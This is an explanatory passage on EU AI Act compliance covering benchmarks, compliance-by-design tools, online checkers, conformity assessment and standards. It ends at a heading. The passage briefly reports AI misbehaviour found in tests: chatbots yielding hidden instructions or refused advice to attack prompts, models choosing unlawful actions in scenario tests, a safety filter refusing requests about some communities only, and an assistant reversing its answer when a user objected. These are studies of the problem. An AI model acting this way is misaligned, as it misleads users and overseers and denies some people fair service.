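Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Without waiting for official benchmarks, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI connected the Act to existing ones for large language models in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024).

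They started from six of the seven principles in Recital 27, leaving out accountability, and searched the Act for duties related to each. They turned these duties into 18 technical requirements and found benchmarks for 12. The others include explainability, for which they found no adequate tool. To test robustness, they added spelling mistakes, dialect or new phrasing to exam questions and measured whether a model still answered correctly. To test resilience to attacks, they used prompts designed to hijack a model's task or make it leak its instructions. They converted each result to a score between 0 and 1 and took simple averages.

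None of the 12 models they tested had a perfect score. The results below are for four of them. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

| Model | Robustness | Resilience to attacks | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

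Smaller models tended to be less robust, and nearly all the models did poorly on fairness. Every model scored a perfect 1 on privacy, but Guldimann and colleagues concluded that the benchmark could not detect whether a model had memorised personal data.

The overall scores are less useful. Mixtral-8x7B reached 0.74 despite scoring only 0.32 for resilience to attacks, because it did well in other areas, such as avoiding toxic language. Guldimann and colleagues justify simple averages by noting that the Act does not rank its requirements. But a provider must meet each requirement, so strong results in other areas cannot compensate for poor security.

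They also found that no model complied with the Act, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training, and concluded that nobody could currently build a high-risk system on these models. The duties for models did not yet apply in 2024. The conclusion also goes too far, because the Act's high-risk requirements apply to the finished system, and a company can obtain missing information by contract.

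### Later versions and other tests

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the COMPL-AI suite. According to their *COMPL-AI*, they are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy for the best models or whose answers may have leaked into training data. The new suite has five benchmarks for robustness but still only two for resilience to attacks. The methods have also changed, so old and new scores are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. A provider that reported a score of "0.77" in its technical documentation in 2024 could not use the new suite to show that its model had improved.

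Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, built a dashboard on COMPL-AI for the bank BNP Paribas, where engineers test a system and different people, the managers, approve it. In a trial, ten people, mostly research staff, took an average of 56 seconds to answer a question about test results with the raw files and 30 seconds with the dashboard. Everyone used the two in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain.

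The dashboard's main benefit is letting a reviewer open a score and see the answers behind it. In one review at the bank, a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. An engineer had to search a 209-line log to find that the score came from ten answers. If five of ten were right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Quériaux and colleagues describe their scores as technical proxies, not legal conclusions.

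Other researchers test how models act rather than how they answer exam questions. In May 2026, the non-profit foundation Aithos published LARA, a test of 12 models in ten scenarios based on the GDPR and the AI Act, as ActuIA reported. The best model chose an unlawful action in 46% of cases and the worst in 93%, according to IT Brief UK. These scenarios are closer to real work than exam questions are, but ten cannot represent the many uses the two laws cover.

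### What a benchmark score proves about a system in use

A benchmark score describes one version of a model on one set of tasks. Guldimann and colleagues tested models in isolation and acknowledge that nobody can translate their scores into a finding of compliance without agreed standards. For the CV-screening system, a robustness score from exam questions does not cover the parser, the company's instructions, the shortlist threshold or two-column CVs. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) similarly finds a gap between the performance popular benchmarks measure and the risks EU rules are meant to control.

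Low benchmark scores are more informative than high ones. If a model obeys simple hijacking prompts, the company needs another model or strong defences around this one. If the model resists them, the company has learned only that those prompts failed. Benchmarks also help companies compare suppliers and notice when a new version has become worse.

To show that its own system is accurate and robust, the company has to test the whole system on realistic CVs, including damaged and manipulated ones. Even such testing is not conclusive. The revised system passed its test on career breaks and still failed in the employer's round, where a recruiter typed in a requirement that the test had not included.

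## Compliance by design: methods, tools and limits

The company behind the CV-screening system has turned Articles 9 to 15 into a log, an override function, a set of tests and a parser that removes employment dates. It made many of these choices one at a time, and some only after applicants had lost their chance of an interview. Compliance by design means making them systematically. Developers build the law's requirements into the system and their own way of working from the start, and keep the evidence as they go. If they instead finish the product and then ask a lawyer whether it is legal, the parser, the contract with the model's supplier and the sales brochure are already expensive to change.

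### Enforcing a rule or keeping it open to challenge

After the employer's recruitment round went wrong, the company made its software reject the requirement "no gaps in employment". This is *techno-regulation*, technology that affects behaviour as a rule would, whether or not anyone intended it to. In its strictest form, it makes a breach impossible, so nobody has to catch the recruiter's mistake. But the block also stops a hospital that is allowed to hire only nurses with recent practice, and the hospital can't contest the rejection with the software.

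The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt coined the term "legal protection by design" for building into technology the protection that people get from fundamental rights and the rule of law, including the ability to contest a decision. In *Legal Protection by Design*, she distinguishes it from "legal by design", in which programmers translate legal norms into code so that compliance becomes fully or partly automatic. She considers this a contradiction in terms, because someone has to interpret a legal norm before it can be applied, and others must be able to dispute the interpretation. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from the same research project, adds that norms nobody can contest in court are not legal norms but "discipline, management or administration".

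Following Hildebrandt, the company would keep the block but let a recruiter apply for an exception. The hospital would explain why the job needs recent practice, a second person would approve the request, and the system would log the reasons. A rejected nurse could challenge those reasons in court. Hildebrandt was writing about the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and she counted its duties on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as examples of legal protection by design.

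*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) instead proposes compiling legal duties into "machine-executable deployment gates". A system would receive a digitally signed licence only if the lowest of its five scores, for matters such as risk and human control, reached a threshold set for the country and sector. Courts could inspect the records behind the licence, but the scores would determine the decision. The two forms of compliance by design differ in whether a person can still question the software's conclusions.

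The closest legal model for compliance by design is data protection by design. Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to build the core principles of data protection into the design of systems that process personal data (Bygrave, 2017, *Data Protection by Design and by Default*). *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, 2021) argues that no single way of implementing this duty is right for every case. High risks and a sensitive context call for stronger measures, while high costs and a limited scope of processing can justify weaker ones.

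The AI Act kept this flexibility but changed who owes the duty. Article 25 of the GDPR binds the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which in hiring is usually the employer. An employer that buys finished software can rarely redesign it, though it can choose another product. The AI Act places its design duties on the provider, who can change the software's design.

### One clause, from text to evidence

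Under Article 14(4)(d), the people who oversee a system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An engineer cannot test this requirement as written, so the company splits it into four abilities. For each one, it assigns an owner, chooses a control and a test, and decides what evidence to keep.

| Ability | Owner | Control | Test | Evidence |
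|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not use the system | Product manager | A switch takes a vacancy out of scoring | Switch off 20 test vacancies and look for scores | Signed test report |
| Disregard the output | Interface designer | Recruiters can invite anyone without opening the score | Trial users invite ten low-scoring applicants | Recording of each step |
| Override the output | Lead developer | A button adds people to the shortlist or removes them | Make 50 changes in simulated vacancies | Log entries |
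| Reverse the output | Lead developer, with customer support | A rejected applicant can re-enter the selection | Reverse 50 rejections that have taken effect | Log entries and copies of letters |

In the last test, the software restores all 50 applicants to the shortlist, but 12 of them have already received a rejection letter and might ignore an invitation. The engineers think they have reversed the output because the database is correct, but the company's lawyer reads "reverse" as restoring the applicant's chance at the job. The company adopts her reading. It now holds rejection letters for 24 hours, and if a recruiter reverses a rejection after that, it sends the applicant a correction with a new interview date.

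The lawyer had not known when the letters went out, and the engineers had not known that the word could cover them. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) describes this as a general problem. An engineer asked to assess robustness looks for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer thinks of obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's work.

Their earlier mapping (Buscemi and colleagues, December 2025) applies the method to the whole high-risk regime. It groups the duties under 11 headings: the seven requirements of the 2019 Guidelines, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. It splits these into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 checks. Each check is a control or a test, and applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. Buscemi and colleagues recommend assigning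 owners with a responsibility chart that defines everyone's role in each activity.

The entries for Article 14 show why a company should not use such a list unchanged. All seven are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over at any time. A product with a working override button would pass even if recruiters never opened a rejected applicant's file. Three of the seven concern users' consent, their preferences and their ability to switch AI functions off, none of which Article 14 requires. No entry covers automation bias, which Article 14(4)(b) names, so a company that treated the list as complete would overlook it.

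Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the mapping with an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks, which they are studying with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Some entries record completed work, such as testing the system with synthetic attacks, while others are still instructions, such as documenting who may authorise its deployment. The case shows that the mapping can organise a compliance file for a real product, but does not address whether the product complies.

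*MARLA* reports a pilot that produced more evidence about the method itself. Buscemi and colleagues tested a customer-service chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg for bias. They began with seven demographic categories, such as country of origin, and the bank's customer-service staff expanded these to 11 in a workshop. The staff then sketched more than 100 test cases in English, French and German, which led to thousands of test runs.

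The chatbot showed no overt discrimination, but its safety filter refused some requests that mentioned certain communities and accepted equivalent requests about others. Nobody had designed the tests to find this. A team that had split the legal requirement into a fixed list at the start could have missed it, so a company should expect to revise its list after the first round of tests. There was no comparison group, and Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that their framework improved the outcome.

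### Governance-as-Code

A list of checks goes out of date when the software changes. Many software teams therefore use a *pipeline*, a series of programs that tests each new version and releases it only if it passes. Governance-as-Code, a September 2026 framework by Paul and Nandy, adds 43 legal checks to such a pipeline. It runs 15 before deployment, 14 as a condition of release and 14 while the system is in use. Each check returns a pass or a fail, and the software stores the result under the article it relates to.

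Paul and Nandy start from the claim that the Act's drafters had in mind predictive systems, which sort cases into fixed categories. They find seven gaps when they apply Articles 8 to 15 to generative systems.

| Gap | Why it arises | What the framework checks or does |
|---|---|---|
| Varying output (Article 10) | The same input can produce different answers, and the system may choose its source documents anew each time | Recording the documents and versions behind each answer |
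| Origin of training data (Articles 11 and 53) | A company that builds on another's model does not control the model's data | That the supplier's summary exists, and that the company documents the data it controls |
| Continuous conformity (Article 9) | New instructions or source documents change behaviour without changing the model | Such changes trigger new tests |
| Oversight at speed (Article 14) | An agent can act before a person reviews it | Each action has a suitable form of review |
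| Open-ended robustness (Article 15) | No fixed set of right answers exists, and the Act gives no number | Results against a threshold the provider has declared |
| Emergent abilities (Article 9) | A model may acquire skills that nobody foresaw | Monthly tests for new abilities |
| Fairness of generated text (Article 10) | Bias can lie in tone or emphasis, not only in a decision | Eight measurable features of the text |

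Several of these affect the CV-screening system even though it produces a score. If the company rewrites its instructions to the language model, the shortlist may change while the model stays the same. A check that compares only model versions would miss this.

For robustness, the provider calculates its threshold with a formula:

threshold = the larger of (minimum level) and (documented baseline − permitted decline)

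Suppose the company's documentation claims that the system resists 96% of test attacks. The company permits a decline of three percentage points and takes a minimum of 90% from a published benchmark. The threshold is the higher of the two resulting figures, 93%. A new version that resists 188 of 200 attacks, or 94%, passes. With 200 attacks the margin of error is about three points, so the true rate on attacks of this kind could be below the threshold, but the rule compares only the measured rate with the threshold. If the company had claimed 91%, the permitted decline would have given 88%, so the 90% minimum would have been the threshold.

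To check for biased text, the tester changes one detail about the person in a request, such as age or nationality, and measures features of the answer such as its reading level, caution and strength of advice. The system passes if no feature shows a statistically significant difference between groups. A biased system is therefore more likely to pass when the sample is small. If the same rule were applied to shortlisting, with true rates of 44% for one group and 34% for another, an ordinary significance test would miss the difference about seven times in ten with 100 CVs in each group, but almost never with 2,000. The company's own test for career breaks avoids this weakness because a small sample makes it harder to pass.

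### What the trial of Governance-as-Code found

Paul and Nandy compared their automated checks with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers on two business systems. One was a chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day in a regulated field. They classed it as high-risk under the Act's rules on creditworthiness. The other system generated marketing texts. The audit had found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the text generator, and the automated checks found the same 12.

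Over six weeks, the chatbot's operator rebuilt its document collection three times without a new risk assessment, and the rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The framework detected the first rebuild by comparing digital fingerprints of the collection, but this comparison could only show that the collection had changed. The 500 questions were needed to show that the answers had become worse. Of 200 test attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice it was supposed to refuse.

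Another finding depends heavily on how the legal requirement is translated into a number. The chatbot's team reviewed 50 answers a day, which according to the check was far too few to detect a quality deviation of 5% with 95% confidence. If "detect" means finding at least one bad answer, the sample of 59 calculated for the hiring agent is enough, and the team was close to it. If it means estimating the error rate to within five percentage points, the team could need 385. Article 14 does not settle which meaning applies.

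The chatbot audit took 72 hours by hand and 18 hours with the framework. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures it flagged, so the framework saved time mostly on collecting evidence. This benefits a company that releases a new version every week and would otherwise audit once a quarter.

The trial does not establish that the checks would catch most breaches of the Act. It covered only two systems, and an audit based on the same reading of the law could miss the same breaches as the framework. The reported coverage of "43/43" refers to Paul and Nandy's own checks, which leave out the quality management system, the conformity assessment procedure and registration. The checks also rely on someone having already classified the system correctly. Paul and Nandy say that three of the problems would trigger penalties, but two of these concern Articles 9 and 14, which do not apply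 to credit tools until December 2027. They acknowledge that a pass certifies only that a system meets the criteria someone has encoded.

### A tool that writes requirements from documentation

Governance-as-Code needs someone to write the checks. TERE4AI handles the earlier step of writing the requirements. It stores the Act as a network of individual duties, permissions and exceptions, each linked to the text it comes from. A language model reads a system's documentation and proposes facts about it, with a quotation for each, and a person can correct them. In the files of an open-source program for ranking CVs, the tool failed to find 38 of 44 facts. A conventional program derives the risk level from the facts, and the language model then writes requirements for that system and cites the provisions they are based on.

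Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested it in November 2026 on the CV-ranking program and on a tool that analyses medical images. It produced 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics rated a random sample of 37, all based on Articles 9 to 15, on a scale from 1 to 5. A majority gave all 37 at least a 4 for correctness and completeness, and 35 of them at least a 4 for clarity. A majority also found 36 specific to the system.

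These are good marks, but the study's design limits what we can conclude from them. The experts were not lawyers, and they compared each requirement only with the provisions it cited, so a missing provision could not lower a mark. Nearly all the marks were 4 or 5, so they barely separate better requirements from worse ones. A standard measure of the experts' agreement was close to zero, the level expected by chance. A second language model that judged the same sample matched the experts' majority on correctness and completeness every time, but a judge that approved everything would have done the same. The researchers did not compare TERE4AI with any other method, such as giving a general chatbot the same documents.

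The experts' objections are more informative than their average scores. Several requirements came from provisions that apply only under certain conditions or give the provider a choice, such as testing in real-world conditions. One expert complained that the word "must" had created a duty the Act does not contain. TERE4AI selects the articles that apply to a system but does not check whether each provision within them applies. This error could lead the CV-screening company to spend money on an optional procedure, though a lawyer would probably notice the mistake in minutes.

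The image tool was harder to classify than the CV-ranking program, which all five experts agreed was high-risk. TERE4AI labelled the image tool high-risk because it can predict bodily characteristics from scans. Three experts agreed, one considered it prohibited, and one could not tell.

The tool also reads only the documentation, not the code. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV-ranking program named program files that no expert had opened. If the company's documentation claimed that its parser removes employment dates and the parser did not, TERE4AI would write requirements that were sensible for the documented system but not for the real one. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues do not claim legal compliance and recommend that people review the output.

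### Online compliance checkers

A small company is more likely to begin with a free online checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) collected 45 of them and examined 12 in detail. Eight were questionnaires, two were chat assistants, and two, one of which is COMPL-AI, analysed technical material. The study checked each tool for references to 18 articles of the Act.

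| Articles | Tools that covered them |
|---|---|
| 5 and 6 (prohibited practices, high-risk classification) | 10 of 12 for each |
| 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14 | 5 of 12 for each |
| 12 and 15 (logging; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) | 4 of 12 for each |
| 27 and 49 (fundamental rights assessment, registration) | 3 of 12 for each |

Only the two technical tools left out Articles 5 and 6. Of the eight questionnaires, only one covered any of Articles 9 to 15, which set the design requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's own checker covered none of them. A few questions can establish that software ranks job applicants, but not whether its test data are good enough. Tao and colleagues fairly add that a tool built only to classify systems needs to do no more than identify the risk class. A tool also counts as covering an article if it addresses it at all, whether or not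 it does so correctly.

The researchers entered six invented cases, including a CV-screening system, into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". The averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%. The count is based on a list of 213 words and phrases, so it does not distinguish evasive sentences from properly cautious ones. A report should use "may" if the answer depends on a fact the user has not supplied. Tao and colleagues' better-founded complaint is that the reports often failed to identify the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer.

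The reports also contained few practical instructions. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 did not tell the user what to do. Most of these stated a legal duty, which is useful to someone who did not know about it but does not tell an engineer what to build.

None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers made sense. One questionnaire classified any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the Act's ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public spaces. A chat assistant running on GPT-4o classified a system as prohibited, but on GPT-5 it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. In another conversation, an assistant changed its classification after the user objected. A provider could try to get a convenient answer by objecting repeatedly or by describing a ranking tool as software that "organises applications".

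The researchers inspected the tools in September 2025 and did not measure what companies do with the reports, so their warning about a "false sense of compliance" is plausible but untested. They sensibly advise treating the checkers as a starting point. A checker could confirm to the CV-screening company that recruitment software is high-risk, but the company could also learn this from one line of Annex III.

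### The objection from open wording

Better software could fix many of these faults. Some legal scholars argue that a deeper problem would remain, because the law's wording resists programming. Applied to the AI Act, their case has five parts:

1. The Act's central requirements use open terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently" representative data.
2. What such a term requires depends on the circumstances, so someone has to judge it in context.
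3. A program needs a definite condition, which a developer must write before the case arises.
4. The developer therefore has to choose one reading of the term from several possible ones.
5. So a passed check proves that the system satisfies the developer's reading, which may differ from what the law requires.

Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes made a similar argument about data protection in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded* (2013). They concluded that lawyers should not read privacy by design as a duty to program legal rules into software, and that it would be more productive to foster the right attitude among the people who build and run the systems.

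*Early Lessons Learned in the ENDORSE Project* (Olislaegers, 2012), a paper on a European compliance software project, explains why more careful drafting would not fully solve the problem. A more precise rule can fix a vague term, but other terms have what philosophers call open texture, which means they seem clear until an unforeseen case arises. For example, "goods" seemed to mean only physical objects until someone stole electricity. Legislators also choose open wording deliberately, so that a rule can cover new situations and the people bound by it can decide how to fulfil it. If software makes that choice for them, they may stop thinking about it, yet they remain liable for the result.

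The claim about open terms is true of the most important requirements but not all. A program can verify that the instructions for use contain an accuracy figure, or that two people confirmed a biometric match. Many duties combine precise and open terms. Software can enforce the six-month minimum for keeping logs, for example, but it cannot determine how much longer is "appropriate" for a hiring tool.

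Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues argue that the developer's choice does not have to be fixed and hidden. They propose *softcoding*, which keeps thresholds and conditions separate from the program so that users can inspect and change them and judges can review them. Governance-as-Code similarly records each threshold with its justification. If a court rejects the company's limit of five percentage points for career breaks, the company can change one number without rewriting the software. Both approaches make the developer's interpretation of the law easier to dispute and correct, but they still depend on it.

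Compliance assessments by people also depend on a choice of interpretation, as software checks do. A lawyer who advises that 40% is an acceptable rate for finding qualified applicants has chosen one interpretation, and Article 9(8) requires every provider to define its metrics and thresholds before testing. Unlike a fixed check, a lawyer can reconsider after learning an unexpected fact. *MARLA* accepts that much of conformity assessment will depend on expert judgement, because there are no settled thresholds for bias, robustness or accuracy. It recommends documenting how assessors reach their conclusions so that others can compare them.

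The most practical reply to the objection is to use tests to collect evidence and flag cases, but not to decide them. Olislaegers likewise thinks compliance software can handle open norms if it gives users choices instead of hard-coding an answer. Suppose the company is about to release a new version of the CV-screening system. If the instructions lack an accuracy figure, the software blocks the release, since no reading of the Act permits leaving it out. If the selection rates of men and women in the simulated vacancies differ as much as they did in the employer's round, the software holds the release until a lawyer and someone who knows the jobs have reviewed the gap and added their reasons to the file.

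This answers the objection for the flagged cases. The cases that pass are harder because nobody looks at them. Like the recruiter who saw only the shortlist, the company's reviewers see only what the developer's rule selects. As a similar remedy, reviewers can examine a random sample of passed checks, including the thresholds behind them, and ask recruiters and applicants' representatives what the checks leave out.

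Stored evidence also allows a company to correct its interpretation of the law later. If a court decided that even a gap of three points for people with career breaks was too wide, the company could apply the new limit to its old test results. The revised system, with a measured gap of two points and an upper limit of 4.6, would no longer pass. The company could then use the logs it still holds to identify applicants with career breaks whom that version had left off a shortlist.

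## What legal conformity means and how it is shown

From 2 December 2027, before the company can sell the CV-screening system, it must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach a CE marking and register the product, in addition to its own release checks. The AI Act distinguishes these steps from conformity itself, although a buyer could easily mistake any of them for proof that the system is lawful.

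| Term | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | The system actually meets the essential requirements in Articles 8 to 15 | Whether the provider and the employer obey other laws |
| Presumption of conformity | The provider followed a cited standard, so an authority must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless it can show otherwise | Every requirement the standard does not cover |
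| Completed assessment | The provider or an outside body has checked the system by the Act's procedure | Whether the checker was right |
| CE marking | The provider states publicly that the system conforms | Whether the statement is true |

A small firm could meet every requirement with its own methods, but it would have to prove this without the help of a presumption of conformity. A firm that follows a cited standard exactly could still break a rule that the standard does not cover. A careless firm could unlawfully attach the CE marking to a system that keeps no logs, and the marking would look the same to a buyer as a lawful one.

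### The company's steps before sale

Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for how the organisation works. It must cover at least 13 matters, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The company's risk file records its limit of five percentage points for career breaks. The quality management system specifies who may set such a limit, who must approve it, and what happens if a new version fails the test. Article 17(2) lets the company, which has 30 employees, adapt the system to its size, but not lower the level of protection.

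Once the technical documentation is complete, the company assesses the system itself. Article 43(2) prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for all Annex III systems except biometric ones. Under Annex VI, the provider makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the essential requirements.
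3. It verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

In the third check, the company's compliance officer finds that the documentation describes version 1.6 of the parser, while the product about to go on sale contains version 1.7. A developer had corrected an error with Polish dates after the last signed test. The career break test was therefore run on the older version, and the company repeats it. Annex VI does not require the officer to be independent of the developers or to show her findings to anyone outside the company. Nobody else has to compare the versions before the sale.

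The company then signs the EU declaration of conformity. Under Annex V, the declaration must state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility" and must reference any harmonised standards the provider used. Because the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with the GDPR, although Annex VI does not require anyone to check this. By signing, the company takes responsibility for meeting the essential requirements and cannot pass it on to the language model's developer.

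For software, Article 48 allows a digital CE marking that people can easily reach through the interface. The company puts the marking on the recruiters' start page. Finally, it registers itself and the system in the public EU database and uploads a copy of the declaration. A rejected applicant who knows the product's name can read the company's claim of conformity, but not the technical documentation behind it.

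A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, requires a new assessment. The company can avoid some repeat assessments by stating in its documentation that it will adopt new versions of the same language model if they pass all its tests. But it had not planned its later block on the requirement "no gaps in employment". The block improves compliance, and it is unclear whether "affects" in the definition includes improvements, so the cautious choice is to repeat the assessment.

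### When an outside body must assess the system

The Act calls an outside assessor a *notified body* because a member state has notified the Commission of the assessor's competence. AI in a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment that the law for that product prescribes. If that law requires a notified body, the same body also checks whether the AI meets the Act's requirements.

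Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by a notified body. Under Article 43(1), their provider may choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, for the essential requirements. Neither exists yet, so every such provider would need an outside assessment. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for the police or for migration and asylum authorities.

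The notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. It can demand further tests or carry out its own, and it has access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. It may examine the trained model only if other reasonable means have failed. Its certificate for an Annex III system is valid for up to four years, and the notified body audits the provider periodically during that time.

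Even an outside assessment can miss a dangerous product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland was assessing its quality system. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test the devices, although it had to act on evidence that something was wrong. Product law at the time required an assessor to examine what the manufacturer presented, and PIP had concealed the silicone.

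There may not be enough notified bodies ready by December 2027. The Act's rules on designating them have applied since August 2025, but member states were slow to create the authorities responsible. The delay in standards adds to the problem, because without standards more biometric systems need a notified body. Bisconti and Galisai add that assessors will need cross-training to understand both general AI standards and the rules of each sector.

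Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas, including hiring, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity and resources. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep the CV-screening system under self-assessment even if self-assessment worked badly.

### How a standard gains legal force

A European standard is a voluntary document that private organisations write. A *harmonised standard* is one they write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

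CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first standardisation request in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. Experts from national standards bodies draft each standard in the committee. Bisconti and Galisai explain that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An annex whose name begins with Z maps the standard's clauses to provisions of the law. The draft then goes to a public enquiry and normally to a final vote.

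The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in a reply dated 12 February 2026 that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, without drafting or voting. It also said that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Bisconti and Galisai write that independent consultants scrutinise the mapping annex, but for the AI Act the Commission has decided to rely on its own experts.

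These experts use a checklist from the consultants' reviews. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. These aims conflict where the law is vague. For example, a standard that set the largest acceptable gap for people with career breaks would be interpreting the word "acceptable" in Article 9, but if it set no limit, each company would choose its own.

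The European Parliament or a member state can object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

A cited standard benefits providers mainly by shifting the burden of proof. A provider that follows one can point to a method the Commission has already reviewed instead of having to explain why its own method is good enough, and an authority that disagrees has to show why the result still breaks the law. Bisconti and Galisai stress that the provider must still comply with the law.

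### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286:2026, the standard on quality management systems, is the first to complete this process for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. None of the standards for Articles 9 to 15 is finished.

Annex ZA of EN 18286 limits the presumption of conformity to two provisions. One is Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain. The other is the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The annex also warns that using the standard does not ensure compliance with the whole Act.

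Suppose a market surveillance authority investigates the company after the employer's recruitment round. It first asks whether the company had a proper procedure for approving software changes. If the company followed EN 18286, the authority has to presume that the procedure satisfies Article 17(1) unless it has evidence to the contrary. The authority then asks whether a gap of almost five percentage points for people with career breaks was an acceptable risk. This question falls under Article 9, so the company has to defend its limit with its own evidence.

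The presumption of conformity does not extend to Article 15, because a provider can follow a sound procedure for testing accuracy and still build an inaccurate system. Descriptions of the standard can make it sound broader than it is. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a consumer organisation's statement that the standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. This is accurate in the sense that a quality management system needs procedures for all of these.

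*prEN 18286* (2025), the CEN-CENELEC draft that went out for comment, defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, whereas ordinary business quality standards mostly aim at customer satisfaction. Under the draft's definition, a shortlist that breaks the law would be a poor-quality product even if the employer were delighted with it. The draft also has chapters on suppliers, changes to AI systems and incidents, and a clause on environmental sustainability, for which the Act sets no binding design requirement.

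The draft also has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. This could fill a gap, because Article 9 does not require the company to consult people with career breaks. But the draft labels the annex "informative", meaning optional, so a company could skip the consultation and still claim to follow the standard.

The standard's subject is also a poor fit for one item on the Commission's checklist. Under that item, a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses on competence and resources. The Commission still cited the finished standard, presumably because Article 17 itself regulates the organisation.

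Article 42 of the Act provides two other limited presumptions. If a provider has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting in which people will use it, the law presumes compliance with Article 10(4), which concerns that setting. If the system has a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme, the law presumes compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 that the certificate covers. *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) calls this second presumption "bounded" and shows that the same certificates have a different effect under other product laws. A company therefore needs to read a supplier's certificate carefully before relying on it.

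### ISO/IEC 42001 and common specifications

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. Private certifiers audit companies against it. The certificate can show customers that a company manages AI in an organised way, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for supporting Article 17 because it defines risk differently and its management system has a different overall objective. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, not harm to other people. A hiring system's penalty for career breaks might count as a small business risk if it never lost the company a customer, but it would still be a serious risk to applicants' rights. The difference is only partial, because ISO/IEC 42001 also includes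 an assessment of how an organisation's AI affects individuals and society.

The draft of EN 18286 contains a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to the ISO standard can reuse its procedures for training staff or controlling documents. Bisconti and Galisai recommend importing clauses from global standards where possible, because this saves international companies from running two systems. They accept that Europe needs its own text where EU law imposes duties that no global standard contains.

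*Common specifications* are the Act's alternative to harmonised standards. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt technical rules if, for example, the standards it requested are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Providers that follow these rules gain the same kind of presumption of conformity, while those that do not must justify their own solutions as at least equivalent. Providers therefore have a stronger reason to follow common specifications than standards.

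In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications under Article 41, although the late standards seem to be the case that article was written for. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Providers could learn from guidance how the Commission reads the law, but following it would give them no presumption of conformity. If the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are not ready by December 2027, the company will still have to meet those articles and justify its own methods for each.

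### Whether private committees should decide questions of rights

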